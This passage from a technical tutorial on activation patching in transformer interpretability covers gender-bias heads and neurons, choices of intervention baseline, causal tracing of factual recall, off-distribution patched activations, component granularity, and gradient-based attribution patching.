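Of the three strongest heads, 5.10 attends to the person who fits the stereotype, 5.8 to the words just after that person, and 4.6 to the other person. Three of the ten strongest heads (5.5, 5.8 and 5.9) also appear as induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task. A head with a large effect on gender bias is therefore not necessarily specialised for gender.

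The other 134 heads may still matter, even though ten heads match the full effect. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, which lowers the total for all heads. A group containing only heads that increase the effect can therefore reach that total before it includes all of them.

For neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Patching about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of these neurons were in layers 0 and 1. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems, because patching the embedding alone is certain to reproduce the total effect, whatever the model has learned. The two prompts differ in one word, so replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is equivalent to typing "man", and every later activation follows. The embedding is one of thirteen layers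 of neurons, or about 8% of the total, and the 4% found in the experiment is only half of that. No small group of attention heads is guaranteed to reproduce the total effect in this way.

The pattern also depends on the intervention and the model. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the neuron effects were spread across all layers. Two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, depended on how the experimenters scored a continuation of several words. None of these models showed GPT-2's sharp drop in neuron effects after the embeddings.

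### Direct plus indirect

For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, both for the ten strongest heads individually and for all heads patched together. Vig and colleagues had not expected this, because a transformer is nonlinear. When all heads were patched together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except the distilled version, so most of the effect of swapping the pronoun came from changes in where heads attend.

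To check for interaction, Vig and colleagues compared the pure and total indirect effects for every head and every Winobias example. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, which is close to perfect agreement on average, but it explained only 78% of the variance, so the two effects can differ noticeably in individual cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity to how little the prompts differ. They found a rank correlation of only 0.603 between the two effects across heads on the gender-bias task, so the effects can rank the heads quite differently even when they almost add up.

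In the neuron experiments, additivity holds by definition. Patching every neuron reproduces the model's output on the changed prompt, so the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

### Testing the claim of synergy

When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0. When they patched all the neurons together, the effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons "combine synergistically".

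The score itself could produce much of this gap because, as in the toy network, logit shifts that simply add give an interaction once the score exponentiates them. A patch that shifts the logit difference by d has an effect of E = eᵈ − 1, so two patches with shifts of d₁ and d₂ have a joint effect of

e^(d₁ + d₂) − 1 = (1 + E₁)(1 + E₂) − 1 = E₁ + E₂ + E₁E₂

The effects of many neurons compound. If 400 neurons each have an effect of 0.01, their individual effects sum to 4.0, but their combined effect is 1.01⁴⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 52.5.

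The averages published by Vig and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, though the calculation here is not theirs. When an individual effect, eᵈ − 1, is small, it is close to the logit shift d, so separate effects that sum to 4.0 imply logit shifts that sum to about 4.0. If those shifts added, the joint effect would be e⁴ − 1 = 53.6, a little under half of the actual 112.3. The actual joint effect is 28 times the sum of the separate effects in the ratio score, but in logits it is ln(113.3) = 4.7, compared with about 4.0 for the sum.

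| Model | Sum of separate effects | Actual joint effect | Joint effect if logit shifts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 53.6 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32.1 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7.2 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17.2 |

In the distilled model, the separate effects add up to far more than the actual effect, which is the opposite of synergy. In the large and XL models, they add up to less than a tenth of it.

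Averaging over prompts could explain some of the shortfall, because a few prompts with large shifts dominate an average of exponentials. If the summed shifts are normally distributed across prompts, a standard deviation of 1.2 logits would raise the prediction for GPT-2 small to 112.3 without any interaction. That much variation is plausible, since the average effects for female and male professions in that model differ by about two logits. For the large and XL models, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.2 logits.

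Overlap between layers, by contrast, makes synergy look smaller than it is. Patching a neuron in layer 0 also changes the neurons it feeds in later layers, so the sum of 4.0 counts some of the same influence more than once and is too high. Vig and colleagues found that neurons at the same index in successive layers often have similar effects, which they partly attribute to the residual connections. If the embedding neurons accounted for 2.0 of the 4.0, for example, adding their shifts would predict a joint effect of 6.4, yet patching that whole layer must give 112.3. Because the exponential score exaggerates synergy while the overlap hides some of it, comparing 4.0 with 112.3 cannot show how much synergy there is. A better test would measure logit differences for each prompt and patch one layer at a time.

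The score also affects the contrast with attention heads, which Vig and colleagues describe as working mostly independently. For heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. The heads' effects are small, and in that range the exponential is almost a straight line, so shifts that add up to 0.20 logits give a joint effect of 0.22. Heads could therefore interact as much as neurons do and still look far more additive on this score.

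Later work gives other reasons to expect interactions. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found that interventions on single neurons have strongly nonlinear effects on a model's output, and they designed a method that accounts for interactions between neurons in different layers. Yan and colleagues patched pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effects differed from the sums, though they used the ratio score, which itself introduces the E₁E₂ term. They also found a group of at most 15% of the model's MLP output neurons with a joint effect of about 8,655 on the professions data. This far exceeds the effect of patching every neuron, but it does not require synergy, because a group selected to leave out the neurons that push towards the stereotype can have a larger effect than the full set even if all the shifts simply add.

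### Changes since 2020

Recent studies still compare prompts that differ in a gendered word and replace activations to find the components responsible, but they have changed the direction of patching, the search method and the range of models. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default, so most studies measure the total indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues measured the pure one. Yan and colleagues kept the datasets and the ratio score but replaced greedy selection with a method that patches each component to an adjustable degree and tunes all the degrees at once. On the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, this took about 5 minutes, against nearly 17 hours for greedy selection. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same framework to models that process images, but calculates the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from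 the total, so the two always sum to the total. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), a study of machine translation, ranks heads by how much they attend to "he" or "she", then tests the top candidates by ablation. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews later work that mostly places biased heads and neurons in the final layers, including a 2023 study that found GPT-2's gender-bias heads mainly in the last four. Those studies used other methods and data, so they do not show that Vig and colleagues' measurements were wrong, but they leave it unsettled whether GPT-2 carries gender bias in its middle layers.

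## Choosing the intervention baseline

The result of a patch can depend on the intervention baseline, as it did in Vig and colleagues' experiments with "man" and "person". The baseline has two parts, the reference input and the replacement activation that overwrites the component's own. In ordinary activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another prompt. In ablation, it may be zero, an average or a constant found by training, and there may be no reference input.

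### Features that both prompts share

A patch can detect a component only if the component's activation differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The prompt is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and calls for a location. The choice of comparison prompt determines which of these properties a patch can trace.

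| Comparison | What differs | What a patch can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Language | Where the model represents the language | Factual recall, if it works the same way in both languages |
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | Landmark | Components that identify the landmark or retrieve its location | Components that register English, or that the answer is a place |
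| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same prompt with "country" in place of "city" | Attribute requested | Components that select which fact to retrieve | Components that identify the Colosseum |

An Italian translation may split into a different number of tokens than the original prompt, so the activation at a given position in one prompt may have no counterpart in the other.

The indirect-object task allows finer comparisons because the names, their positions and their roles can vary separately. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's list of alterations to a prompt of the form "John and Mary … John", where the correct answer is "Mary".

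| Altered prompt | Right answer | What a patch traces | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | The names themselves | Which position holds the repeated name |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer's identity and its position | Which two names are available |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer's identity | Its position, since the answer is still the second name |
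| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice | The first two names |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Nearly everything the task depends on | Features of the sentence template, such as the need for a name |

Comparing results across rows shows more than any single row. A head that carries only the answer's position would have an effect in the second row but not the third, while a head that carries the answer's identity would have an effect in both.

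Even within one sentence, the choice of which token to change determines which heads appear. Zhang and Nanda ran denoising experiments on 500 indirect-object prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With logit difference as the score, they obtained these results:

| Tokens changed in the corrupted prompt | Heads that help the right answer | Heads that hurt it |
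|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" become unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The first experiment found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. The second found all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads, probably because the corrupted prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to", does not contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head redirects the name movers' attention, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's output supplies the missing name directly. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have missed a main part of the circuit.

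### Replacements and what they remove

A matched prompt with a token swapped is the most controlled baseline. Zhang and Nanda call this technique symmetric token replacement. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, and both must be sentences of a kind the model normally handles, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The drawback is that such pairs take work to find. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that each task needs its own construction and that some behaviours may have no suitable one.

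With Gaussian noise, the experimenter doesn't need to find a second prompt. They add random numbers to the embeddings of the important tokens, which obscures the information those embeddings carry. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still recover the right completion, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

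The other common replacements overwrite the component's activation directly, without changing the prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning in the network, and a component's normal activation may be far from zero on every prompt. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues used a variant that averages over altered prompts that lack the relevant information.

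Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, drawn at random. Unlike an average, this is an activation the component actually produces, but it carries information specific to the other prompt. If a name mover's activation comes from a sentence about Anna, inserting it raises the logit of "Anna" as well as removing the support for "Mary".

Li and Janson call these two consequences spoofing and deletion. Deletion removes information that the rest of the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or can contradict what other components report. They argue that only deletion measures a component's importance, and they propose a replacement that keeps spoofing to a minimum. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant a* that does the least damage:

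a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated and original models' predictions

The constant replacement with the lowest average loss is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and a randomly drawn activation gives a loss equal to the average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

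Li and Janson applied each replacement to every attention head and MLP module in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They then compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from matched prompts, which had random names in place of the original ones.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
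| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled activation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to spoofing, since both methods remove all the information the component carries about the prompt. But their conclusion depends on what "importance" means. If a head outputs the same vector on every prompt in the task, the best constant is that vector, and optimal ablation gives the head an importance of zero even if the model would fail without it. Mean and resample ablation also miss this constant contribution. Zero ablation can detect it, which is a reason to use that method, despite its crudeness, when the constant contribution is of interest.

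### Dependence on a component

An ablation compares Y(x, M(x)), the model's output on prompt x when the component has its normal value, with Y(x, a), the output when a replaces that value. The input stays at x, so the experiment has no total effect, and its result cannot be expressed as a share of a total effect. The result measures how much the output on x depends on the component having its normal value instead of a.

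Suppose the mediator in the earlier toy network adds a fixed 5 to its copy of the input, so that m = x + 5, and the output is r = x + m. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises r from 5 to 7, a total effect of 2. The mediator's value rises from 5 to 6, so its pure indirect effect is 1, half of the total. Setting m to zero while keeping x at 1 lowers r from 7 to 1, a drop of 6, which is three times the total effect. Replacing m with its average over the two inputs, 5.5, instead lowers r by only 0.5.

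| Experiment on the mediator | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Patching between x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation at x = 1 | 6 |
| Mean ablation at x = 1 | 0.5 |

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The zero-ablation figure includes the fixed 5, which plays no part in how the network responds to a change of input.

Resample ablation comes closer to mediation analysis. The replacement M(x′) comes from a real prompt x′, so each run is a noising run with x′ as the reference input, and it measures the total indirect effect of changing x′ to x. Averaging over random choices of x′ combines these effects across different comparisons. To express the result as a share of the total effect, the experimenter would also need to measure that effect for every pair of prompts.

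### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known use of noise as a baseline is the study by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find which activations GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, uses to complete a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They collected 1,000 prompts for which the model already produced the right answer, and ran each one in three ways:

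1. In the clean run, they stored every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the tokens that name the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated the run with ten different samples of noise.
3. In the restoration run, they used the same noisy embeddings but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

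This is denoising, so subtracting the second run's score from the third's gives the pure indirect effect. The score was the probability of the right answer, which has its own drawbacks as a metric. Noise reduced the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, and Meng and colleagues report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two regions of the network restored the answer. One was at the last token of the prompt, in the late layers, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. The other was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

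To see which modules were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single module had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

A further experiment tested whether the MLPs produced the effect or merely passed it on. Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the last subject token as before, but froze the MLP modules there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, because the information could no longer pass through the middle MLPs. Restoring higher layers still had an effect, because the MLPs had already contributed by that point. Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such change.

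Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on these results. The middle MLP modules take in a representation of the subject at its last token and output stored facts about it. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact, and they tested the mechanism by editing the weights of one.

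The pattern held on average, with exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for Mitsubishi Electric. The last word of each name adds little to what the model needs. The average pattern reappeared in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and when noise was also added to the token after the subject. Noise of a single standard deviation barely lowered the probability of the right answer. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings worked but had smaller effects. All of these variations still relied on random noise.

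### Noise compared with token swaps

Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject either with noise or by swapping in another real subject. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, with the same number of tokens but different answers, and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token. They reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with swaps. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, depending on how many layers they restored together, and the gap remained whether they scored probabilities or logit differences.

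To find out why, they turned to the indirect-object task, where Wang and colleagues had described what the main heads do. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the second "John" is swapped for "Mary", the pattern stays the same but the two names exchange roles, as they should. When noise is added to the second "John", the heads attend almost equally to both names, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

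The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. Restoring them brought the logit difference to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. The restored activations were the same in both cases, but after noise they did not return the name movers' attention to normal, which suggests that the noise also reached the name movers by other routes.

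Duplicate token head 0.10 normally helps by signalling that "John" has occurred before, but under noise it seemed to hurt the right answer. The head is in the first layer, so it takes in the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely vanished.

Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise probably disrupts the model's normal processing, though they call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise as illusory. The factual-recall gap may also arise because swapping the Eiffel Tower for Kinkakuji Temple preserves the information that the subject is a famous building, while noise removes it. Components that recognise a building would count towards recall under noise but not under swaps. Some of the noise peak's extra height may therefore come from testing the effect of removing more information, rather than from an error.

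Noise does not always exaggerate localisation. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Nanda found that effects were up to four times as concentrated with swaps as with noise for addition and subtraction, and nearly equally concentrated for multiplication. They also tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The two methods identified mostly different attention heads, and only the results from swaps agreed well with earlier, more detailed studies of the task.

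Li and Janson tried a third baseline for factual recall. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant and measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered. With this constant, restoring the attention modules of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6%, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% under noise. Training may have inflated the high peak, because Li and Janson trained the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, although they evaluated it on separate prompts. Training does not easily explain the low values, since it should have raised them too.

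The early-site peak for MLPs is weaker evidence that facts are stored in a few middle layers than it appeared in 2022, because its height depends on the choice of baseline. The peak's location is reproducible when the baseline is noise.

### Activations outside the normal range

Swapping tokens keeps both prompts normal, but the patched run can still contain a combination of activations that no real prompt produces. For example, if we copy one head's activation from one prompt's run into the other's, that head may indicate that "John" is the repeated name while the rest of the residual stream represents a sentence in which "Mary" is repeated.

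Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily such states arise. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its normal values fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal activations. Copying the first number of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that if experimenters patch enough pairs, this happens with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common techniques, and each produced patched activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal ones differ from each other.

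Such a departure can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing after that step changes. Likewise, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusual size makes no difference. Whether this is acceptable depends on the claim. A patch can leave the final output unchanged and still alter the layers in between, which matters if the researcher wants to describe those layers.

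The harmful cases are those in which the patch activates a part of the network that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. There are two normal activations of class A and two of class B. To turn a class B activation into a class A one, the experimenter adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

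| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

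Both patches produce the expected answer, A, but the first does so entirely through u₃, which is zero for every normal activation. An experimenter who saw only the scores would conclude that the first patch had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

Averages can also be unsafe replacements. In the same network, both A activations have positive scores, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives all three units a value of zero, so its score is not positive.

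A patch may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. At a context value of 0.5, the patched B activation still gives A. At 0.9 it gives C, although no normal activation would do so at that value. Testing only at 0.5 would miss this, and testing every context is impossible in practice.

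Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions in an activation to patch. During training, they add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation and the average of normal activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty moved the patched activations closer to the normal range without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In a small synthetic network, a version of the penalty used on its own reduced a measure of the gap between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

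Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general test for which departures are harmful. The penalty also does not directly help when patching a whole attention head, because there are no directions to learn. Their advice to report how far the patched activations depart from the normal range, and to repeat the intervention in different contexts, is more useful there.

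*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) implements the first part of this advice for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far each patched activation lies from normal activations, relative to their usual spread, and flags the distant ones. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has little effect and harmful if the effect is large. This rule is only a rough guide, because a patch with little effect in one context may have a large effect in another.

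### Unintended differences between prompts

A pair of prompts may differ in more ways than the researcher intended. In one of Zhang and Nanda's pairs, one prompt asks for the continent of the Schreckhorn and the other for the continent of Afghanistan. The answers are Europe and Asia, but the Schreckhorn is also a mountain and Afghanistan a country. Patching between the prompts can pick out components that distinguish mountains from countries, even if those components contribute nothing to finding the continent.

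Topic is a common difference of this kind. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) examines how it affects the search for components behind toxic language. Toxic replies are more common on some topics, such as politics, so a component that only responds to politics can appear responsible for toxicity. The researchers grouped prompts into three topics, weighted the data to balance the topics, and estimated how much of the effect passed through each MLP module. In both models they tested, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, the adjustment spread responsibility for toxicity over more modules.

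The result is preliminary because only 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic, and toxicity rates differed little between the three topics. Fotouhi and colleagues also estimated the effects from recorded activations instead of patching them, so their method needs statistical assumptions that patching avoids. One is that different prompts could have produced the same activation, which is doubtful when the prompt determines every activation.

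With patching, the measured effect still depends on how the prompts in each pair differ. If every toxic prompt concerns politics and every harmless one concerns cooking, the patched runs measure the combined effect of changing topic and tone. Pairs on the same topic would isolate the effect of tone. A second set that changes the topic but keeps the tone would show which components also respond to topic.

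### Matching the baseline to the question

The choice is easier once the question names both the property of interest and what should stay fixed.

| Question | Suitable baseline | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry one particular piece of information? | A matched prompt that changes only that information | Components that respond equally to both prompts stay hidden |
| Does a component carry a name or its position? | Separate pairs that change one and keep the other | Needs a task in which the two can vary independently |
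| Does anything outside a proposed circuit contribute? | Prompts that change every relevant property, such as all the names | The patched run is more likely to combine conflicting information |
| How much does the task depend on information from this component? | A learned constant, or the mean over the task's prompts | A constant contribution counts as nothing |
| Does the model need the component's output at all? | Zero ablation | Much of the damage may come from an abnormal state |
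| Where does information about a subject matter, if no matched prompt exists? | Noise or a learned constant in place of the subject's embeddings | The result may depend on the noise level or on how the constant was fitted |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because they narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit. With larger changes, the choice between noising and denoising also matters more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by each method. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, 0.919 when the indirect-object names swapped places, and 0.509 when new names replaced all of them (0.15 in GPT-2 medium). A study that replaces all the names should therefore report both directions.

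A researcher studying where GPT-2 XL retrieves a landmark's city, for example, could start with pairs of landmarks of the same type, in the same country and with names of equal token length, but in different cities. The total effect on each pair shows whether the model distinguishes the two landmarks. Pairs from different countries would then test whether the same layers matter when more of the answer changes. Adding noise to the landmark's name would show which additional layers respond when the model can no longer identify the landmark.

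## Choosing the component: layers, heads, neurons and directions

After choosing the prompts and the replacement, a researcher has to decide which activations to overwrite. The options range from the whole residual stream at some layer to a single direction within one module's activation. Large components mix many kinds of information, whereas smaller ones come closer to carrying a single piece. Smaller components take longer to test, however, because there are far more of them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer components.

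### The size of a sweep

A sweep patches every component of one kind, one per run. The table gives the number of patched runs for GPT-2 small on the office sentence, which has 14 tokens.

| Component | Patched runs | What a large effect means | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 12 × 14 = 168 | Information that matters to the answer is at this position by this depth | Which earlier component put it there |
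| Output of one attention or MLP module at one position | 24 × 14 = 336 | This module's output carries some of that information | The heads or neurons inside the module |
| One head, at all positions | 144 | This head's output carries some of it | The head's different functions |
| One MLP neuron, at all positions | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | This neuron's value affects the answer | The unrelated patterns that activate the neuron |
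| One direction in an activation | No finite number | Changing the activation along this direction changes the answer | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
| One learned feature, at all positions | 294,912, with 24,576 features per layer | Changing the feature's strength changes the answer | Information that the set of features fails to capture |

These counts are for one pair of prompts and either noising or denoising, and exclude the clean and corrupted runs. Over 500 pairs, patching the residual stream takes 84,000 runs and patching the neurons takes 18.4 million.

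Some of these runs are unnecessary. GPT-2's heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. If two prompts differ only at the tenth token, the second "John", their activations at the first nine tokens are identical, so patching those activations changes nothing. Only the other five positions need patching, which takes 60 runs for the residual stream.

### The residual stream

Patching the stream at the last position after the last layer always restores the clean output, because the remaining normalisation step and matrix multiplication depend only on the copied values. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the indirect effect there exactly equals the total effect. The same is true of patching every position at any one layer, as long as the two prompts line up token by token, because everything later is computed from that layer's output. As with the embeddings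 in the gender-bias study, a score of 100% at these sites is therefore no evidence about how the model works.

A stream sweep is useful because it shows the layers at which the effect moves from one position to another, which is where attention heads carry the information across. In the office example, patching the embedding of the second "John" has the full effect, and so does patching the stream at "to" after the last layer. The effect moves between these two positions mostly at layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads.

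Patching a single position in a middle layer need not reproduce the total effect, because later heads can still take corrupted information from other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz use two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer did. The effect can also exceed the total. In Pythia-410m, patching both words restored 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. A figure above 100% can be correct, because a run that mixes two prompts can favour the clean answer more strongly than the clean prompt does.

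### Modules and windows of layers

A module's output is only what that module adds to the residual stream, so patching it shows whether attention or an MLP contributes the information at a given depth. Because a single module's effect can be very small, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLPs at once in their study of factual recall.

Zhang and Nanda checked how far such windows differ from their parts. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the peak for the windows was higher every time:

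| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Restored one at a time, the layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the gap. If only layer 15 is restored, the MLP in layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted stream, so its output reflects the corruption. Restoring both layers replaces that output too. The layers may also together perform a computation that none of them can perform alone.

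The probability score can produce a similar gap by itself. Suppose the right answer has log odds of −3 in the corrupted run, and restoring either of two layers raises them by 2, whether or not the other is restored. The probability is then 4.7% with neither layer restored, 26.9% with one and 73.1% with both. Each layer alone adds 22 percentage points, but together they add 68, which is 1.54 times the sum of their separate effects. The score probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically found joint peaks at least 20% higher across all their settings, including those that used logit differences.

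In this example, whichever layer the experimenter restores first adds 22 points, and the other adds 46. Nothing in the model determines the order, so the experimenter can attribute the effect only to the window as a whole. A peak centred on layer 15 in a ten-layer sweep means some combination of about ten layers matters, and layer 15 itself may contribute little. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single effects are small.

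### Heads and neurons

Attention heads are few enough to test them all, and each can only move information between positions. But a head's output is a vector that can carry several kinds of information at once, and Mueller and colleagues report that heads almost always have more than one function. Patching the whole output also combines changes in where the head attends with changes in what it copies from there.

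A neuron's activation is a single number, but it can be just as ambiguous. Mueller and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A large effect from this neuron would not show which of the three mattered. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept its own direction, a particular weighted combination of many neurons. Testing neurons one at a time may also miss a concept stored this way, because each neuron carries only a small part of it. Searching over groups of neurons is impractical, because a single layer of GPT-2 small has 2³⁰⁷² possible groups.

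### Estimating a sweep from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the thousands of patched runs in a sweep with an estimate from calculus. Let δ = M(x) − M(x*) be the change in a component's activation between the two prompts. Denoising adds δ to the activation in the corrupted run. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation in the corrupted run, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

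Y(x*, M(x*) + δ) = Y(x*, M(x*)) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

pure indirect effect ≈ g · δ

Taking the gradient in the clean run instead estimates the total indirect effect. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g for every activation in the model. Estimating the effect for every component therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whether the components are 144 heads or 36,864 neurons.

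The first-order estimate is poor where the output curves between the two activations, and attention is a common source of curvature. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and s is the difference between their attention scores. The weight on "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). In the clean run s is 6, so the weight is 0.9975. If a noising patch to an earlier component changes s to −6, the weight drops to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the head is already saturated at s = 6, so the gradient there is only 0.0025. The first-order estimate is therefore about −0.03, which would miss 97% of the change in attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that where the gradient is close to zero, the score is small no matter how much the component matters.

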